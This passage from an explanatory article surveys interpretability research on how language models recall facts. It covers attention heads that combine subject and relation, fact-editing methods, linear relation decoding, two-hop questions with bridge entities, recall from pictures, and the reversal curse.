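Chughtai and colleagues examined the individual heads, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They wrote 106 prompts covering 10 relations, and kept only facts where the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. For each prompt, they listed wrong answers that fit the subject, such as "Rome" for the Colosseum's country, and wrong answers that fit the relation, such as "Spain".

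Both lists matter because the usual measures can miss part of the computation. An experiment that measures only the difference between the logits of "Italy" and "Spain" won't detect a component that raises the logits of all countries equally, even though that component helps "Italy" beat "Rome", "ancient" and every other word that isn't a country.

The researchers also refined direct logit attribution by splitting each head's contribution to a logit into the parts that come from each earlier token. They added up the parts from the subject's tokens and the parts from the relation's tokens, averaged each total over all prompts with the same relation, and sorted the heads by the ratio:

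- A subject head gets more than 10 times as much of its contribution from the subject as from the relation.
- A relation head gets more than 10 times as much from the relation as from the subject.
- A mixed head lies between these limits.

The limit of 10 is somewhat arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, and the boundaries of the mixed group are especially fuzzy.

Subject heads tend to specialise in a kind of attribute. One head in layer 21 raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan, "soccer" for David Beckham and "tennis" for Roger Federer. Another, in layer 17, raises "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman" for the Colosseum. These heads are active even when their speciality is irrelevant. For example, after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball" considerably. Chughtai and colleagues call this a misfire, and it explains why words like "Rome" rank high when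 the correct answer is a country.

After "plays the sport of", relation heads raise the scores of "soccer", "tennis", "football" and other sports by much the same amounts whoever the athlete is. To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with those from a prompt about a different athlete. On average, the model did no worse. For countries, the same replacement slightly reduced the right answer's lead.

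Mixed heads take information from both the subject and the relation. For Tom Brady's sport, a head in layer 22 adds 0.89 to the logit of "football" from his name and 0.56 from the relation. A mixed head can raise the logit of a wrong answer more than that of the right one. For the Colosseum's country, one in layer 26 adds 1.21 to "Rome" and 1.07 to "Italy".

The MLPs at the last position mostly behave like relation heads. In a prompt about which country the Eiffel Tower is in, their combined output favours the first tokens of country names such as Niger, Burkina Faso and Georgia, and France often isn't near the top. But for some relations, these MLPs also have an indirect effect that depends on the subject, and Chughtai and colleagues don't explain this effect.

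### Adding two incomplete answers

The model can find the right answer by adding these contributions, even if no single one identifies it. Consider an example with invented numbers and only three tokens, "Italy", "Rome" and "Spain", whose logits all start at 0. If the subject adds 3 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation adds 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain", then "Italy" has the highest total, with 5 against 3 for "Rome" and 2 for "Spain".

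| Token | From the subject | From the relation | Total | Probability from the subject alone | Probability from the relation alone | Probability from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 5 | 48.8% | 46.8% | 84.4% |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 | 48.8% | 6.3% | 11.4% |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.4% | 46.8% | 4.2% |

"Italy" is tied with "Rome" when only the subject contributes, and with "Spain" when only the relation does. When both contribute, "Italy" has a probability of 84.4% because it is the only token that receives both contributions.

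Chughtai and colleagues suggest that models tend to use this method because it needs fewer sequential steps. The heads can work independently, without another component first identifying the exact fact. Small contributions to wrong answers do little harm as long as the right answer ends up with a much higher score. The method fails if one contribution to a wrong answer is too large. If the subject added 6 to "Rome" instead of 3, "Rome" would score highest even though it isn't a country.

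#### What a sum cannot do

A pure sum also has a limit that better numbers cannot fix, just as a sum of contributions from first names and surnames could not pick out the basketball players. Suppose one person was born in Paris and died in London, and another was born in London and died in Paris. Let f be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "London". If f is the sum of a term for the person and a term for the relation, then

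f(first person, born) + f(second person, died) = f(first person, died) + f(second person, born)

But the left side has to be positive, because "Paris" is the right answer in both cases there, and the right side has to be negative, because "London" is the right answer there.

The prompts in the study don't raise this problem because the relations that apply to the same kind of subject have different kinds of answers, such as an athlete's sport, league and country. To distinguish a person's birthplace from their place of death, both of which are places, a model needs some step in which the relation affects what it takes from the subject, or the subject affects what it takes from the relation.

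Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of such steps, all involving countries. For example, the layer 17 head that raises "Italy" and "Rome" gives more weight to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city. This is the mechanism that Geva and colleagues proposed, but Chughtai and colleagues consider it relatively unimportant for their prompts.

Facts about the subject can also move to the relation's tokens before they reach the last position. In Pythia-6.9B, a head in layer 26 took its input from the relation's tokens but still raised "basketball" for Jordan and "soccer" for Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation to the subject, the head raised the same set of sports for every athlete. Heads therefore divide less cleanly into subject heads and relation heads in this larger model, and the researchers expect larger models in general to use more sophisticated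 methods.

The evidence for such movement is weaker in the mixed heads of Pythia-2.8B. Blocking attention from earlier relation tokens to the subject worsened the right answer's average rank, measured from the relation's tokens, from 1,278 to 1,446. But one head on the Taj Mahal prompt accounts for almost all of that change. In the other 17 cases, the rank worsened by 9 places on average.

### How much each part contributes

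Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These figures leave out several components that lowered the logit.

To check that the model needs each part, Chughtai and colleagues removed the direct contribution of one type of component at a time. They left its effects on later components in place so that later layers would not compensate. The table shows how much the average loss rose for four of the relations. The loss is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability.

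| Relation | Normal loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| plays in the league called the | 1.58 | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

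For countries, a loss of 0.51 means the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 60%. Removing the relation heads' contribution raises the loss to about 4.1, which corresponds to a typical probability of less than 2%. For an athlete's sport, removing the subject heads has little effect, probably because the mixed heads also supply information about the athlete. Seven of the ten most important heads for that relation are mixed.

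Every type of component matters for at least some relations, but how much each type contributes varies a lot between relations. The dataset is small, with 6 to 15 subjects per relation, and covers simple categories such as sports and countries. The researchers found the same three types of head in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so the types are not specific to one model.

### Editing the subject or the relation

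If the subject and the relation contribute separately, changing one should affect other facts that share it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, found this problem in ROME, the editing method that writes a new fact into an MLP at the subject's last token. After an edit made GPT-2 XL give Chinese as Lionel Messi's native language, the model also gave Shanghai Shenhua as his club.

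To find where the model processes the relation, they first repeated causal tracing with noise added to the words of the relation instead of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, restoring a component's output at the last relation token recovered 2.23 percentage points of the answer's probability on average, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. A large effect at this token is not surprising, because it was also the last token of the prompt.

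To see what the vectors contain, Liu and colleagues collected 200 possible answers for each relation and counted how many of the top 50 tokens at the last position were on the list. The share rose until about layer 36 of 48. Removing MLP outputs reduced it much more than removing attention outputs did, which fits the finding in Pythia that MLPs raise the scores of many answers of the requested kind.

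They then developed RETS, an editing method that changes an MLP in layer 36 at the last position instead of an earlier MLP at the subject. It includes a constraint meant to protect facts about other subjects. The table gives the share of tests in which GPT-2 XL preferred the intended answer.

| Edit | Same fact in other words | Same relation, other subjects | Same subject, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
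| ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| RETS without the constraint | 67.2% | 35.1% | 86.9% |
| RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |

In the last two columns, the intended answer is the original one. An edit at the subject damages other facts about that subject, and an unconstrained edit at the end of the relation damages the same kind of fact about other subjects. Both results are expected if the model adds up separate contributions, although an edited vector that is too strong could cause similar damage. The constraint helps considerably but doesn't remove the trade-off, and RETS edits carry over to other wordings much less well than ROME edits.

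### The relation as a function of the subject

Another way to describe recall is to treat the relation as a function, with the subject as its input and the attribute as its output. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that a very simple function is a good approximation for some relations:

output vector ≈ W × subject vector + b

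Each relation has its own matrix W and vector b, which are the same for all subjects. The researchers estimated W from how the output vector responds to small changes in the subject's vector, averaged over a few examples.

This description has much in common with a sum of heads. The term b doesn't depend on the subject, so it can raise the scores of all countries at once, like a relation head. The term W × subject vector extracts facts from the subject, like a subject head. A subject head's output is also a linear function of the subject's vector once its attention weight is fixed. The important difference is that W changes with the relation, so "was born in" and "died in" can extract different cities from the same vector, which a pure sum cannot do.

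Liu and colleagues object that the linear account still treats the relation only as a way of reading attributes from the subject, and leaves out the attributes that the relation itself adds at the last position. The term b could represent such attributes, but the formula doesn't show which parts of the model supply them.

#### Passing the subject to the end of the prompt

In a third account, the model moves the subject itself to the last position and finds the attribute there. Lv, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), mainly using GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. They combined 15 countries with 15 wordings of a question about the capital. They also tested questions about who developed a product, and larger models up to Llama 2 7B.

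In GPT-2 small, the sequence at the last position is roughly as follows:

1. In layer 9, the country's name becomes readable with the logit lens. Head 8 of this layer is one of two heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, and both mostly copy the country's name.
2. The MLP in layer 9 strengthens the output of that head slightly and weakens the outputs of most others.
3. In layer 10, the MLP shifts the vector from the country towards its capital. Before this MLP, the logit lens gives the country 54% and the capital 28%. After it, the figures are 29% and 32%.

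The second step relies on approximating the MLP's output as a weighted sum of the heads' outputs plus a remainder. The important head had the highest weight, but it was only 0.08, while another head's weight was −0.64. The MLP therefore seems to make the country stand out mainly by removing other information.

For the third step, Lv and colleagues compared the remainder in layer 10 with the direction that leads from the country to the capital. They projected the remainder onto the plane of the two tokens' unembedding vectors and found a cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 means the same direction. A random vector in a plane would come at least this close about one time in ten, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. They found a similar result in GPT-2 large (0.821). The change in the probabilities is better evidence that the MLP favours the capital.

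The steps aren't completely separate either. Head 8 can also map a country directly to its capital, even when it receives only the country's embedding. GPT-2 small therefore uses at least two routes, one in which attention supplies the capital and one in which a later MLP does. The second route differs from the account by Chughtai and colleagues, in which the MLPs at the last position mostly raise the scores of all answers of the right kind. But the models and relations differ, and Chughtai and colleagues also found relations for which the MLPs' indirect effect depended on the subject.

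### Some relations are easier to identify than others

If many heads contribute to recall, their outputs should reveal which relation the model is using. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes to identify this relation in three Llama 3 models and Qwen3 4B, which range from 1 to 8 billion parameters. They removed two names from a sentence, had the model fill them in, and recorded each head's output just before the model produced the second name.

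The probes identified the relation correctly 90–91% of the time when there were five possible relations and five training examples for each. Probes that used the combined output of all heads reached only 75–87%, so adding up the heads' contributions makes the relation harder to read. Probes that used only what each head took from the last token of the subject were right about 65% of the time. That is above the 20% expected from guessing but well below the 90–91%, so the other words evidently matter a great deal. The 65% doesn't depend only on the subject's identity, because the sentence with its blanks came earlier in the prompt and could already have affected the subject's vector.

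The researchers then made the task harder by using 16 relations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100, was 99.2 for the constellation an object belongs to but only 39.8 for "part of". Relations were harder to identify if they had many possible answers, or if other relations often linked the same subjects and answers. The probes for these relations also relied on more heads.

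Popovič and Färber suggest that several relations between the same two names may be active at once and overlap in the model's vectors. Their results are correlations, and the difficulty could also come from the wording of the sentences. They checked whether the probes were just recognising typical words, such as "bridge" for the relation "crosses", but only 5–8% of the errors fitted this explanation well. As with any probe, the model itself may not use the information the probe finds.

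### Questions with several answers

Some questions have more than one right answer. If a prompt asks for cities in Italy and the model has already written "Rome", the unchanged subject and relation would alone make "Rome" the top answer again, so something has to lower its logit for the model to name another city. For example, if the logits were 5 for "Rome", 4 for "Milan" and 3 for "Naples", subtracting 4 from "Rome" would put "Milan" first, and subtracting 4 from "Milan" as well in the next step would put "Naples" first.

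In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) found that the models they studied first promoted all the right answers, including those already in the text, and then suppressed the ones already given. Attention brought in information about the subject, and the MLPs promoted the answers. Attention to the earlier answers then suppressed them, and the MLPs strengthened this effect. A model can therefore recall the same set of answers each time and subtract those already in the text.

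Lv and colleagues found less selective suppression in the last layer, which lowered the probability of correct answers in all the models they tested. Most attention heads there attended to the first token of the prompt and added common tokens such as "and" and "a". The MLP also shifted the vector towards an average of all tokens, weighted by how common they are. When the researchers counteracted both effects in GPT-2 small, the average probability of the right capital rose from 5.5% to 25.9%. They think the suppression protects the model from the large penalty for a confident wrong answer. This makes sense because in ordinary text, "The capital of France is" can also continue with "not" or "a".

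### Examples in place of a question

A prompt can also specify a relation without naming it. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:", a model can answer "Rome" although the prompt doesn't contain the word "capital". Some examples identify the relation better than others. "France: Paris" fits both "capital" and "largest city", so it doesn't distinguish between them. "Turkey: Ankara" fits only "capital", because Istanbul is larger.

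Lv and colleagues compared prompts with no examples, one example and two examples in GPT-2 small. Mostly the same heads had the largest effects in all three cases. With examples, the country and the capital became readable in layer 8 instead of layer 9, and the probability of the capital fell less in the last layer. Without examples, the model often predicted a safe continuation such as "not". The examples therefore seem to help partly by signaling that the next token should be a capital's name, while the lookup works much as before.

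In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how a model represents the relation in such prompts. They identified a small set of attention heads that carry information about the task to the last position, averaged each head's output over many prompts with examples of the same task, and summed the averages. They then inserted this "function vector" while the models processed prompts without examples, and the models often performed the task. The vector evidently represents the relation itself, since it came from prompts about other subjects and still worked with a new one.

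The relation can be separated from the subject in ordinary prompts too. Popovič and Färber report that Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) isolated information about the relation at the last token and transferred it to other prompts. So both an explicit question and a set of examples can supply a relation that the model applies to whatever subject the prompt contains.

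## How a description leads to a name that the prompt does not contain

The fact lookup described so far starts from a name. A prompt such as "An object used to keep off the rain is called" contains no name, and none of its words is specific to umbrellas. The model has to combine "object", "keep off" and "rain" to make "umbrella" more likely than "raincoat" or "roof".

In "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the state is Texas, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A model could answer "Austin" by working out the state and then looking up its capital. It could also answer from a direct link between Dallas and Austin, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that the model identified Texas.

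### From a definition to a word

In the reverse-dictionary task, a model is given a definition and must produce the word. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this task to test 15 open models on THINGS, a database of 1,854 concrete objects. Each prompt contained a few definitions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and ended with a new definition and an arrow. For example, after "a small very thin pancake", the model should answer "crepe". An answer counted as correct only if it matched the word or a synonym listed in the database.

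Accuracy improved noticeably with three examples and levelled off at 12 to 24. When the researchers left out the examples and added "can be called as" to the definition, accuracy was 25.2% lower on average than with 24 examples. The clumsy wording may explain part of the difference, but the examples probably also help by showing that the next token should begin a name, as they did for capitals in GPT-2 small.

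In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with Llama 3 70B. The model named 79.5% of the objects correctly after one example and 89.5% after 24. Another 66 open models showed similar trends, and larger ones generally did better.

Dictionary definitions are easy to find online, so a model may have seen some of them next to the right word in training. Two results from the 2024 study suggest that memorisation doesn't fully explain the model's accuracy. LLaMA2-13B named 74% of the objects in a set of 200 descriptions that people had written for earlier research, compared with 43% for an older model trained specifically for the task. Shuffling all the words of a definition, which breaks up any memorised string, lowered accuracy by only 18%. Much of a definition's effect therefore comes from which words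 it contains, as with the shuffled passages from novels.

The 2025 study also tested whether the model just copies a word from the prompt. The researchers put the test definition among the examples with a wrong label, such as a capital letter or a random word. When this was the only example, Llama 3 70B repeated the wrong label. As the researchers added correct examples for other objects, the model increasingly gave the right word instead. Those examples contain no information about the test object, so they must change how the model uses the definition.

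### What the vector after a definition contains

For every definition, Xu and colleagues (2024) also recorded the vector at the final arrow, just before the model produces the word. A simple classifier used these vectors to sort the objects into categories such as animals and food, and was right about 90% of the time. The classifier reached 78% with vectors from fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. When the models only had to repeat a word already in the prompt, accuracy with the vectors at the arrow was 60–85%. Accuracy was also lower with vectors from the end of the definition, before the arrow.

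Probes could also predict individual properties of the object, such as whether it lives under water, from the vectors at the arrow. They did better on categories and general knowledge than on visual properties.

The 2025 study compared Llama 3 70B's vectors with human judgments. One test used the vectors to predict how people rate the members of a category on a property, such as the speed of animals. Across 52 combinations of a category and a property, the median rank correlation between the predicted and human ratings was 0.82. In another test, people had seen pictures of three objects and chosen the one that didn't belong. Predictions from the vectors matched 52.4% of these choices. Guessing would match a third, and disagreement between people sets a ceiling of about 68%. Errors were most common when people had relied mainly on colour or texture.

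The arrangement of the objects hardly depended on the examples in the prompt. To measure this, the researchers calculated how similar every pair of objects was under one set of examples, did the same under another set, and correlated the two lists. The arrangement produced by one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the arrangement produced by 120 examples, and with 24 or more examples the correlation was about 0.97.

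These results show that a model given a definition produces a vector with a lot of information about the object, including properties the definition doesn't mention. But Xu and colleagues note that models don't necessarily rely on such representations when they generate ordinary text.

### Testing whether the vector can produce the name

*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) combines this kind of reading with a causal test. It tests three small models (Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini) on newly written descriptions of 200 concrete nouns. It is a single-author preprint, and language-model agents wrote the test items, ran the experiments and drafted the text, so the results need independent confirmation.

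The first measure compares two vectors from the same layer. One comes from the word "called" at the end of a prompt that describes an object without naming it. The other comes from the last token of the name in "This object is called [name]". The measure ranks the right name against ten others of similar familiarity and length by how close their vectors are to the description's vector. The score is 1 if the right name is closest, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. Guessing would give an average of 0.27.

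For the second measure, activation patching, Cárdenas Piepereit copied the vector at "called" into a prompt with only "this object" in place of a description, and measured the log-probability of the right name. The gain is this log-probability minus the one measured with vectors from unrelated descriptions, or from the description of a closely related object. Depth is the layer's number divided by the number of layers in the model.

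| Model | Similarity score at 50% depth | Similarity score at 75% depth | Gain over unrelated objects at 50% depth | Gain over unrelated objects at 75% depth | Gain over a related object at 75% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 4.58 | 0.70 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 5.73 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 13.11 | 4.28 |

A gain of 0.11 makes the name about 12% more likely, while a gain of 4.58 makes it almost 100 times as likely. At half depth, the vector at "called" is somewhat closer to the right name than chance would predict, but it can hardly produce the name in another prompt, whereas the vector at 75% depth can. Part of this large effect comes from narrowing down the kind of object, because a related object's description also raises the name's probability. In Qwen2-0.5B, the object's own description makes the name only about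 twice as likely as the related description does.

At half depth, most of the useful information still seems to be at the words of the description. When Cárdenas Piepereit copied the vectors at all of those words, the gain over unrelated descriptions was between 6.8 and 16.6 at half depth and fell to between 0.9 and 3.9 at 75% depth. Over the same range, the gain from copying only the vector at "called" grew. Attention probably carries the information from the description to "called" between these depths. But the large gains at half depth are weak evidence for a representation of the object, because copying all the vectors is almost the same as inserting the description itself.

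A third measure, Patchscopes, gave little support. It inserts a vector into a separate prompt and lets the model put the vector's contents into words. Its scores stayed between 0.29 and 0.35, close to chance.

The study also looked at objects that a model failed to name even though it could pick out the right description when given the name. There were 65 such objects for Qwen2-0.5B, 33 for SmolLM2 and 39 for Phi-3-mini. Patching in all the description's vectors raised the name's probability less for these objects than for similar objects that the model did name. This was true in all three models, but the similarity scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. Some information about the name therefore seems to be present even when the model doesn't produce the name.

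### Entities that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer

In a reverse dictionary, the name is the answer. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", however, the model must first identify Stevie Wonder and then find his mother. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Stevie Wonder the bridge entity.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two steps separately in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. For the first step, they applied the logit lens at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log-probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the song to "Thriller", which has a different singer, and checked whether the log-probability fell.

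If the song made no difference, the score would be higher for "Superstition" about half the time. At the best layer, it was higher in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest. When the researchers changed the relation instead, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", the figures were 63% and 76%.

For the second step, Yang and colleagues moved the vector slightly in the direction that most increases the score for Stevie Wonder. They then checked whether the model's prediction came closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, it did so in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models were therefore better at identifying the entity but no better at using it. The researchers compared predictions instead of checking for correct answers so that the test would also work when the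 model couldn't give the mother's name.

The results varied a lot by question type. For up to 12 of the 52 types, both steps succeeded together in more than 64% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance. In one of the strongest types, the prompt describes a country by its president and asks for its national anthem. Both tests count only the direction of a change, so a tiny increase counts as much as a large one. They show that a route through the bridge entity often exists, but they don't measure how much it contributes to the answer.

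### The layers where each step happens

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers where each step takes place. One of their questions is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer with part of the description missing, because a model that answers "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" might be using a direct link between the song and Ono. They also kept only cases where the model could name the performer when asked directly.

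They read the vectors with Patchscopes, inserting each one into a prompt containing short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and checking whether the model continued with a description of Lennon. The table shows how often they found each entity in questions that the model answered correctly, and the average first layer where they found it. The last column covers a separate experiment, discussed below, on questions the model got wrong.

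| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity found at the end of its description | Answer found at the last token | Failures corrected at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56%, layer 8.9 | 73%, layer 16.2 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49%, layer 7.7 | 71%, layer 16.9 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 | 58% |
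| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75%, layer 5.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73%, layer 5.0 | 77%, layer 13.5 | 62% |

In every model, Lennon became readable at "Imagine" before Ono became readable at "is". Attention knockout and two other tests indicated that information passes from "Imagine" to "is" mostly in the middle layers. Biran and colleagues conclude that the model first resolves the description and then looks up the answer at the last token. MLPs at that position promoted the predicted token more often than attention did, whereas Geva and colleagues had found the opposite for single-step questions.

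Some details fit this sequence less well. In three of the six models, Patchscopes found Lennon at the last token later on average than it found Ono, so the answer may not depend on a recognisable copy of the bridge entity at that position. In roughly a quarter to a half of the correctly answered questions, Patchscopes didn't find the bridge entity at the end of its description. The model may have reached the answer another way in those cases, or the method may have missed the entity.

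Patchscopes worked much better here than in *Before the Word*, partly because Biran and colleagues inserted each vector into every layer of the second prompt, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a success if any continuation mentioned the entity. Cárdenas Piepereit inserted each vector only into the layer it came from. The models and entities also differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

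### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the Dallas question. The researchers used an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that are active on one prompt and how strongly each one affects the others. To keep it readable, they removed the features and connections that contributed least to the output. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the graph contained a step from "Dallas" to "Texas", and "Texas" then combined with a feature for "say a capital" to produce "Austin".

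This arrangement resembles the addition of subject and relation in simpler questions, except that the model has to produce "Texas" itself.

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the features. In one experiment, they replaced the features for "antonym" with those for "synonym", and the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little" instead of "large". They report that they could also manipulate the "Texas" step in the Dallas question.

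When Zahedi and colleagues swapped Gemma-3-4B's internal representation of the state, the capital it named usually changed with it. This wouldn't happen if the model relied only on a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Their edit also shows that the model was still using the state information at the city's name after layer 21 of 34, later than the transfer Biran and colleagues found in most of their models.

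#### Unspoken words in a newer model

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which examines unspoken intermediate concepts more generally, including in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that first estimates how the later layers usually transform a vector:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

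Here h is the vector, W is the unembedding matrix, and "norm" is the usual rescaling. J is a matrix that describes how a small change to a vector in this layer changes the final vectors at the same position and all later ones. The researchers averaged these effects over 1,000 texts. The formula ranks the words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

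When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, though neither word was in the prompt or the output. When they suppressed the representations that the lens detects, the model could still write fluently but had difficulty with more complex internal reasoning. This suggests the model uses such unspoken words in its computation.

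The lens's readings were mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers, and in the last few they showed the predicted next token. Clear intermediate concepts therefore appeared mainly in the middle layers, although the lens may work less well in early ones. In its basic form, the lens also detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it can find "Texas" more easily than a name of several tokens.

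### The timing problem

A bridge entity that first appears in a middle layer may come too late for the usual lookup. Each token passes through the layers once, in order. When the prompt contains "John Lennon", the early layers can add facts about him to the vector at the end of the name. When it contains "the performer of Imagine", the model may not identify him until the middle layers. It can't send the result back through the early layers, so later layers have to retrieve facts about him, such as who his spouse was.

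The average layers suggest how small the overlap can be. In experiments by Hochman and colleagues, LLaMA 3.1 8B had usually finished processing a name by about layer 5, while Biran and colleagues first found the bridge entity at about layer 9 in the closely related LLaMA 3 8B. The gap is only a rough indication because the two studies used different tests and facts. A model can still answer if its later layers also store the fact, and Hochman and colleagues found that deeper layers can often perform the lookup when an experimenter forces them to. But a fact that the model can recall from a name may be missing from the later layers it would have to use after a description.

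To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues collected two-hop questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each step correctly when asked separately. The bridge entity tended to appear at a later layer for these questions than for correctly answered ones, but in only four of the six models. The largest difference was in LLaMA 3 8B, where the average layer was 11.9 for these questions and 8.9 for correctly answered ones.

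They then gave the model another chance to use the early layers. Their method, back-patching, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the question and save the vector at one position in a later layer.
2. Run the same question again and insert the saved vector at the same position in an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue from there and check its answer.

Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. The highest figure was for Pythia 6.9B at the end of the description. At the last token, the most successful patches in LLaMA 2 13B moved vectors from upper layers to lower ones, as expected if the early layers contain facts that the later ones lack.

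However, a failure counted as corrected if any combination of layers gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has almost 500 combinations in which the vector moves to an earlier layer, and some might produce the right answer simply because they disturb the computation. The percentages therefore show how often at least one combination worked, not how much a fixed patch would improve the model. Biran and colleagues say that the method isn't practical without a way to choose the layers in advance, and they expect written reasoning to work far better. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the context and every layer can process it.

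### Pictures instead of descriptions

A picture poses a similar problem because it shows an entity without naming it. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Late to Recall* with vision-language models, which accept both images and text. Many of these models combine an existing language model with a separate network that turns an image into vectors. The researchers could therefore ask about the same entity twice, once by name and once by picture. For example, they showed a model a picture of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it is in.

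Each model first had to identify the entity in the picture, and questions it failed at this step were discarded so that errors in recognition wouldn't count as errors in recall. On 1,000 questions per model, 11 of the 14 models did worse with the picture than their text-only counterparts did with the name. LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped from 30% to 19%, and Pixtral-Large, with 124 billion parameters, dropped from 68% to 56%. GPT-4o dropped only from 77% to 73%, Gemma 3 12B stayed at 40%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B improved from 49% to 53%. Some of the smallest differences may be due to chance.

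Venhoff and colleagues then compared three LLaVA models, which had large losses, with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had small ones or none. With names, all the language models relied on early layers at the name and on later layers at the end of the prompt. With pictures, Gemma and Qwen still relied on both early and later layers, but the LLaVA models used only the later ones. Probes could identify the object in a picture from the early layers of Gemma and Qwen, but their accuracy on the LLaVA models was poor until the middle or later layers.

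To test for a causal effect, the researchers chose questions that each LLaVA model got wrong and its original language model got right. They took the outputs of the language model's early MLPs at the name and inserted them into the LLaVA model while it processed the picture. This corrected 35% of the errors on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions.

The gain supports the timing explanation, but the test gave the LLaVA models considerable help. The inserted outputs came from a model that had read the name, so they may already have contained the requested fact. The researchers also chose the position where they estimated the outputs would push the LLaVA model most strongly towards the language model's answer. Back-patching, the more direct test of timing, corrected only 13% of the errors, no more than the random positions did. The researchers used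 a fixed set of layers for each model, whereas Biran and colleagues counted the best result from many combinations.

The size of the loss also depends on training. Qwen2.5-VL connects an existing language model to an image network, as the LLaVA models do, but its developers trained it on far more images and text. Gemma 3 learned from images and text together from the beginning. Venhoff and colleagues think this training taught both models to identify the entity early enough for the usual lookup. If so, the transformer's design doesn't make the timing problem unavoidable, at least for pictures.

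Asking the models to reason in writing before answering reduced the loss in many cases. Pixtral-Large rose from 56% to 71% with pictures, while its language model rose only from 68% to 72% with names. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 28% to 43%. The timing explanation predicts these gains if the models write down the entity's name, but written reasoning also helps in other ways, and LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't benefit at all.

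## Why recall works better in one direction than in the other

When a model learns a fact only from sentences of the form "A is B", it can usually produce B from a prompt that contains A, but it often fails to produce A from a prompt that contains B. *The Reversal Curse* by Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave this failure its name. In one of the paper's examples, a model learns from the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". Unless other training texts put the description before the name, the model may be unable to say who the first woman in space was.

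### The original experiments

To control what the models had seen, Berglund and colleagues paired made-up names with made-up descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington with the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3 models on short sentences about these people. The name always came first for 30 people, and the description always came first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. Facts about a further 30 people appeared in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such sentences can be reversed.

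The table shows how often the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer to new questions.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

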